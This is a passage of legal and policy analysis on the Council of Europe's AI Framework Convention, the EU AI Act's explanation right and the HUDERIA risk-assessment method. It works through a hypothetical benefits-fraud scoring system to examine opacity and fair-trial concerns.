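The drafters mostly kept duties on states to set up procedures and left out specific rights that the woman could have cited in court. CAHAI had offered its list as material for discussion, so a proposal's omission does not show that governments voted it down. States can also go further than the treaty, as Article 22 confirms.

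### Objections and the drafters' replies

The treaty is weaker for companies that do not act for a public authority. Each state must address the risks they create, but it can choose between applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. The city's contractor cannot benefit from this option. A credit agency that scores people for banks might, although the effect on someone refused a loan can be just as serious. The Council of Europe's explanatory report states that the duty to address the risks is binding whichever option a state chooses. Each state must declare its choice. The drafters expect states that choose other measures to develop their approach over time, but the treaty does not oblige them to do so.

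A government might also label an ordinary policing tool a national security matter to exempt it from the treaty. According to the explanatory report, the exemption applies only as far as an activity really concerns national security, so the treaty still covers regular law enforcement and the other uses of a system that also serves security purposes. Human rights law continues to apply to the exempt activities. These limits are reasonable, but a person who does not know that a system flagged them cannot dispute the national security label, and the treaty creates no international court that could reject it.

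The drafters deliberately kept the wording general because they wanted principles that could apply flexibly in rapidly changing circumstances and very different legal systems. They did not intend to create new human rights. States must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may conclude that its existing laws are enough. There is a good case for some generality, since a detailed treaty written in 2020 might have given no useful guidance on judges who draft rulings with a chatbot. But the wording does not solve the problem that CAHAI started with. Judges in different countries still have to work out for themselves how much explanation a fair trial requires, and they may well disagree.

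The treaty has no court of its own. Its follow-up body, the Conference of the Parties, is made up of representatives of the member states, who exchange information and can make non-binding recommendations. Each state must report on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and individuals cannot bring an international complaint under the treaty. Each state must also have an independent and impartial domestic oversight mechanism with adequate powers and resources, though the drafters accepted that it could be part of a government body.

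The drafters answered that the treaty works alongside existing human rights systems. Under Article 21, it cannot reduce rights that people have under other agreements, so the woman could still complain to the ECtHR about a breach of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights after trying her national courts. The ECtHR cannot rule that a state has violated the Framework Convention, but it can take other treaties into account when it interprets the European Convention, as it did in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008). It might therefore borrow the Framework Convention's Article 14 test of whether a person has enough information to contest a decision. That would give the test more force than it has in the treaty, but only in the 46 states under the ECtHR's jurisdiction.

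### Who is bound, and what EU law adds

The treaty enters into force just over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. Ten signed on the opening day, among them the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. A signature alone does not make the treaty binding, and CAHAI had warned that nobody can force a state to ratify, even one that voted for the text. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the current list of ratifications, which the woman's lawyer would have to check before citing the treaty against the city.

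EU members that join the treaty apply EU rules between themselves on the matters it covers. The main one is the AI Act of 2024, which is far more specific than the treaty. It classifies systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. This excludes purely ancillary tools, such as software that anonymises judgments. Systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits are also high-risk, and the city's system is probably one of them.

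Article 86 of the AI Act comes close to the right to an explanation that CAHAI proposed and the treaty omits. It covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. An affected person who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right and most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

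Under Article 86, the woman could make the city admit that it had suspended her benefit because she scored above 70. She might not be able to make it explain why she scored 82, because the article refers to the system's role in the decision and does not expressly require an account of how the model calculated the score.

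## Assessing a system with HUDERIA

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for the kind of risk assessment that Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires. A public authority or a company can use it to examine a system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, ideally before the system affects anyone.

### Origin and legal status

CAHAI's policy group commissioned the original proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). In January 2023 CAHAI's successor, the CAI, examined a first draft and chose a structure that Vadim Pak's *Introducing the HUDERIA* (2024) describes as three-tiered. The treaty imposes a general obligation, a short Methodology explains how to carry out an assessment, and a more detailed Model supplies practical material such as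 lists of questions.

The CAI adopted the Methodology on 28 November 2024. A year later it adopted the first part of the Model, the resources for context-based risk analysis (COBRA). According to the 2026 publication, the Committee of Ministers approved these resources on 25 February 2026. The formal decision, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of them.

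HUDERIA is not binding. The Council of Europe states that it is not an interpretative aid to the Framework Convention, and according to the preface to the COBRA resources, it is also "not a means for implementing" the treaty. These statements are hard to reconcile with the Committee of Ministers' mandate, quoted by Pak, which asked for a method "to support the implementation of the Framework Convention".

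Completing HUDERIA therefore does not show that an agency's state complies with Article 16, and a claimant cannot prove a breach of the treaty by showing that the agency skipped a step. States and organisations that join the treaty must meet its requirements in full, whichever method they use. The EU joined in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). A completed assessment might still be useful evidence in court. For example, a judge could ask why an agency recorded that nobody could explain the scores and then did nothing about it.

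### Looking for opacity in a benefits system

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a machine-learning system to score 200,000 recipients for possible fraud. Tests on past cases suggest that it would flag 2 per cent of them, or 4,000 people, and that 30 per cent of the flags would be correct. The system would therefore flag 1,200 people who were not entitled to their payments and 2,800 who were, including the woman who scored 82. The agency plans to suspend payments as soon as the system flags someone.

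HUDERIA has four elements, and the agency would normally start with COBRA. A team of lawyers, data scientists and benefits staff first scopes the project by writing down what the system is for, which data it uses, whom it could affect, how much people are involved in the decisions and who is responsible for what. The team then works through lists of risk factors in the system's application, design and deployment. Several of these factors reveal whether the system is opaque.

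Factor B.6.2 covers techniques that are inherently hard to explain, predict or verify, such as large language models or models that keep learning while in use. People may be unable to understand or challenge an output, and this risk grows if the organisation has no other way of explaining it. The agency could build a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the complex one, or estimate how much each input mattered. Both methods are approximations, so the agency should record how often they disagree with the real model. B.6.2 would probably not cover a simple table of points that a supplier keeps secret, because the technique is easy to explain. Factor C.1.2 fits that case better because it covers profiling systems whose subjects may not get the rationale for an output in plain language.

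Under B.6.6, the team checks whether the designers have built in human review for decisions that affect rights. People with the necessary competence, training and authority should be able to override the system, and the system should leave an audit trail. An official at the agency would need to be able to stop a suspension before the woman misses a payment.

Factor C.5.1 concerns "illusory" oversight, in which a person nominally supervises but the system does most of the work. This makes automation bias part of the office routine. If ten officials have 20 working days to review 4,000 flags, each has about 24 minutes per case. Two officials would have less than five minutes. The results of the reviews are better evidence than the time available. If officials confirm nearly every flag when 70 per cent are wrong, they are not really checking them.

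Factor C.7.1 concerns how close the system is to the decision. The risk is higher when it takes or substantially informs a decision than when it gives peripheral support. Automatic suspension is about as close as a system can get. The agency could reduce the risk by using the score only to choose which files an official opens.

Under B.6.5, the team also has to choose suitable performance figures. Suppose that 3,000 of the 200,000 recipients are not entitled to their payments. The system flags 1,200 of them, misses the other 1,800, and wrongly flags 2,800 people who are entitled. It therefore classifies 97.7 per cent of recipients correctly, while a system that flagged nobody would classify 98.5 per cent correctly. The agency could truthfully advertise 97.7 per cent accuracy, but a judge deciding how much weight to give a flag needs to know that seven in ten flags are wrong.

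### A missing link to the right to a fair trial

The team next maps the system's possible impacts. It can look up the system's sector in COBRA Resources F, which lists the relevant areas of concern from the 17 in Resources E. Public benefits appear under "Family life and social care", a row that lists seven areas: physical and mental integrity, privacy, equality, belief, property, health and social security, and children. The row does not include "Justice and administration of justice" or "Rule of law", although the row for migration includes both.

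This nearly reverses the scope of Article 6, whose civil limb covers social benefits but not the entry and removal of foreigners. The link for migration is still sensible, because migrants have other procedural rights, but the omission for benefits is hard to justify. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, lists decisions about who gets public benefits and who gets asylum together as sensitive.

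Resources E also suggests that benefits belong under justice. Its description of that area includes public administration and notes that, in many countries, public bodies decide a wide range of matters before citizens can go to court. A careful team could also reach that area by other routes. Factor A.3.1 gives a system that determines eligibility for social benefits as an example and refers readers to the rule of law. The row for courts covers the "determination of civil rights and obligations", which would include the woman's court case. The lists are illustrative, so the team can add to them. But a team short of time will probably use the row for its own sector, and none of the seven areas in that row cites Article 6.

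A team that does reach the justice area finds Article 6 cited by number and title. The description mentions fair and public hearings, independent tribunals and the public pronouncement of judgments, and the examples of risk include a lack of transparency. The description does not spell out the duty to give reasons or equality of arms. Someone on the team would have to know the case law to see that a court relying on a score nobody can explain may be unable to give reasons for its decision.

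This could change what the agency does. If the team sees the 2,800 wrong flags only as a matter of money, health and discrimination, it will try to reduce their number. It might get them down to 1,400, but those people would still not know why the system flagged them.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

COBRA ends with triage, in which the team roughly estimates how serious and how likely each impact is. The team may conclude that the risk is too small to need further work, or it may abandon the system because the risks outweigh the benefits or because using it would be incompatible with human rights. Otherwise, the team moves on to the more detailed elements of HUDERIA.

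Six "zero questions" help the team to weigh benefits against risks. They cover:

- whether existing methods would solve the problem better
- whether the system would meet the agency's needs
- whether its effects would be equitable across groups
- whether the data are good enough
- whether the agency has the staff and money to manage the risks
- how people might misuse the system

The agency has a reasonable answer to the question about existing methods. If it checked 4,000 recipients at random, it would expect to find about 60 who were not entitled to their payments, while the system finds 1,200. This does not show that the system must be opaque, so the agency should also test a readable model.

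None of the six questions covers whether the agency could explain a decision to the person affected. The team considers this during triage only if it has already recorded a lack of explanation as a risk, so the gap in Resources F could carry through to the decision to go ahead.

### Consulting people and measuring the harm

The second element, stakeholder engagement, is optional. If the agency uses it, the team identifies the affected groups, considers how its members' backgrounds might limit what they notice, sets objectives, chooses a method of consultation and carries it out. Recipients might point out that people in insecure housing often move for reasons unrelated to fraud. Advice workers could read a draft suspension letter and tell the agency whether a claimant would know what to dispute.

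The risk and impact assessment then examines how each harm could occur and rates it on four variables. Scale is how serious the harm is, which for the woman could mean rent arrears and, at worst, eviction. Scope is how many people are affected and how long the effects last. The team also considers how exposed particular groups are. If 10,000 recipients have recently moved and 1,000 of the wrong flags fall on them, 10 per cent of that group is wrongly flagged, compared with just under 1 per cent of everyone else.

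Reversibility is how far the agency can restore people to their earlier position. It can repay a missed month's benefit fairly easily, but it may be unable to get someone's flat back. Probability is the likelihood of the harm, and the agency has a lot of discretion in how to express it. It could correctly report that a recipient has a 1.4 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, or that a flagged person has a 70 per cent chance of being innocent. HUDERIA does not prescribe which figure to use or how to combine the four variables, so two honest teams could assess the same system and one could rate it low risk and the other high risk.

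### The mitigation plan and later reviews

The fourth element is a plan for dealing with the harms. In order of preference, the agency should avoid a harm, mitigate it, restore people to their earlier position, or compensate them.

The agency could avoid wrongful suspensions that follow directly from a flag by continuing to pay people until an official finds an independent reason to stop. If it suspends payments at once, it could mitigate the harm by raising the threshold, replacing the model with a readable one or giving officials more time. To restore a wrongly flagged person's position, it would pay the arrears and delete the flag. It might also compensate her for bank charges or the cost of moving.

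The plan should also cover access to remedies, where appropriate. The Council of Europe recognises that opacity can give one side far more information than the other. It suggests giving people clear and meaningful information they can use in proceedings, but leaves the availability of legal remedies to existing law.

The agency should revisit the assessment throughout the system's life. A change in the benefit rules could make the training data outdated. If the share of correct flags fell from 30 to 20 per cent, the same 4,000 flags would include 3,200 innocent people. Under HUDERIA, the agency decides how often to check and what triggers a new assessment.

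### What a claimant and a judge need from the file

HUDERIA assesses a system, while the woman and the judge are dealing with one decision. The sample table for the assessment has columns for the area of concern, the risks, the result and the mitigation approach, and no place for individual cases. The agency would therefore have to commit itself, in the mitigation plan, to keeping a separate record of every flag. If that record is to support a fair hearing under Article 6, it should contain at least the following:

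| Content of the file | Use to the claimant | Use to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Data about her, with sources and dates | She can correct a wrong address | Checking the facts behind the suspension |
| Main reasons for the score, and how different data would change it | She knows what to dispute | Deciding whether the grounds make sense |
| Model version, threshold and error rates, including rates for relevant groups | She can argue that a flag is weak evidence | Deciding how much weight the flag deserves |
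| What the official saw, checked and decided, and how often officials overrule flags | She can show that nobody examined her case | Establishing whether a person really made the decision |
| The HUDERIA assessment and any later reviews | She can show that the agency knew of a risk | Assessing the agency's safeguards |

If the model is too complex for anyone to state the main reasons for a score, the agency needs a ground for suspension that is independent of the score, such as evidence that the woman has moved out. An official would then open her file because of the flag but stop the payments because of the evidence, and a court could review that decision in the ordinary way.

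With such a file, the agency would also avoid the problem the Dutch government had in the SyRI case, where the judges could not check how the system worked.

### Criticism and the case for flexibility

Users of HUDERIA can change the order of the elements, use only some of them and set their own thresholds. The Council of Europe states that the COBRA resources are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards. An agency could therefore skip the consultation, choose the 1.4 per cent figure and still claim to have used HUDERIA.

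Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, sets out a method for EU-funded researchers that is more prescriptive than HUDERIA, though it is not official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the method uses four fixed levels for likelihood and severity and applies them to each right separately, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. Under this rule, the agency could not offset a severe effect on the right to a fair trial with mild effects on other rights. Someone still has to decide what counts as severe, but fixed levels make it easier to see where two assessments differ.

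HUDERIA is also a self-assessment. The agency that wants the system decides how risky it is, and no outside body has to approve the result, though the guidance mentions independent expert evaluation and, where appropriate, publishing the findings. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper on the equivalent assessment under the EU AI Act, calls for a way to challenge the results and to stop deployment if the system crosses a red line. Under HUDERIA, the woman has no way to make the project team stop, although the team can choose to.

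Much of the promised material was still missing when the Council of Europe published the COBRA resources. A new committee on digital technologies, the CDNET, took over from the CAI in 2026. At its first meeting in April, according to the Council, it was still revising the guidance on stakeholder engagement and had only discussion papers on roles and responsibilities and on procurement. It postponed the documentation templates. The Council set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the guidance on engagement and roles.

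The procurement guidelines could matter most for opacity because they could revive, if only as advice, CAHAI's proposal that public authorities should not buy from suppliers whose trade secrecy blocks an assessment. The delay to the templates is also a problem because, without a standard record, each agency decides what a claimant can later see.

Some of this looseness is deliberate. According to the Council of Europe's *11th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the secretariat and the Turing Institute argued that national authorities know their own political, legal and social conditions best. They also wanted a method that would work for many kinds of AI and keep working as the technology changes. HUDERIA has to be usable alongside other frameworks and in countries outside Europe, and a small council with a harmless chatbot should not have to complete the same assessment as a national benefits agency.

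These are good arguments for letting agencies choose how to score a risk or whom to consult, but much weaker ones for leaving open whether a person who loses a benefit can find out why. The guidance could have kept its methods flexible and still stated that a system should not determine someone's rights unless the authority can give reasons that a court can review.

### Results from the pilots

Seven states tested a draft in June and July 2024: Andorra, Canada, Israel, Japan, Moldova, the Netherlands and Ukraine. Five brought real systems, existing or in development, and the Turing Institute supplied a mock case for the other two. The programme had an introductory session, four three-hour online workshops and a feedback session. The Council of Europe reports that the feedback improved the draft, but its account includes no results for any of the systems.

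The CAI then asked for a more user-friendly text with a core of no more than 20 to 25 pages. It wanted the section on the project summary report moved to an appendix, leaving only a brief description of the main documentation requirements in the core. That made the Methodology shorter, but a claimant and a judge would depend on the documentation.

Ukraine ran a longer pilot with companies in 2024 and 2025, giving each a mentor with legal expertise. The products included a video analytics platform, a fitness app, a career-planning tool and software that fills in doctors' reports. Leslie and Klymchuk report in *From Treaty to Practice* that participants asked for basic human rights training, help complying with the EU AI Act at the same time, and more concrete examples for judging how severe a risk is to different groups. The request for examples supports the criticism that teams lack a common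 standard for rating harm.

David Leslie and Sofia Klymchuk consider the pilot a success, but Leslie led the Turing Institute's team on HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government. They describe what participants thought of the process but do not measure whether it prevented harm. None of the products they list decides on benefits or assists a court.

In a Dutch pilot, fifteen government organisations tried a different method, IAMA, which was developed at Utrecht University to assess how algorithms affect human rights. According to Privacy Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten*, participants valued the discussions between legal, ethical and technical staff, although some found the process time-consuming and some of the questions less relevant. A benefits agency could reasonably expect the same from HUDERIA. Neither pilot tested whether claimants would receive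 better reasons for decisions.
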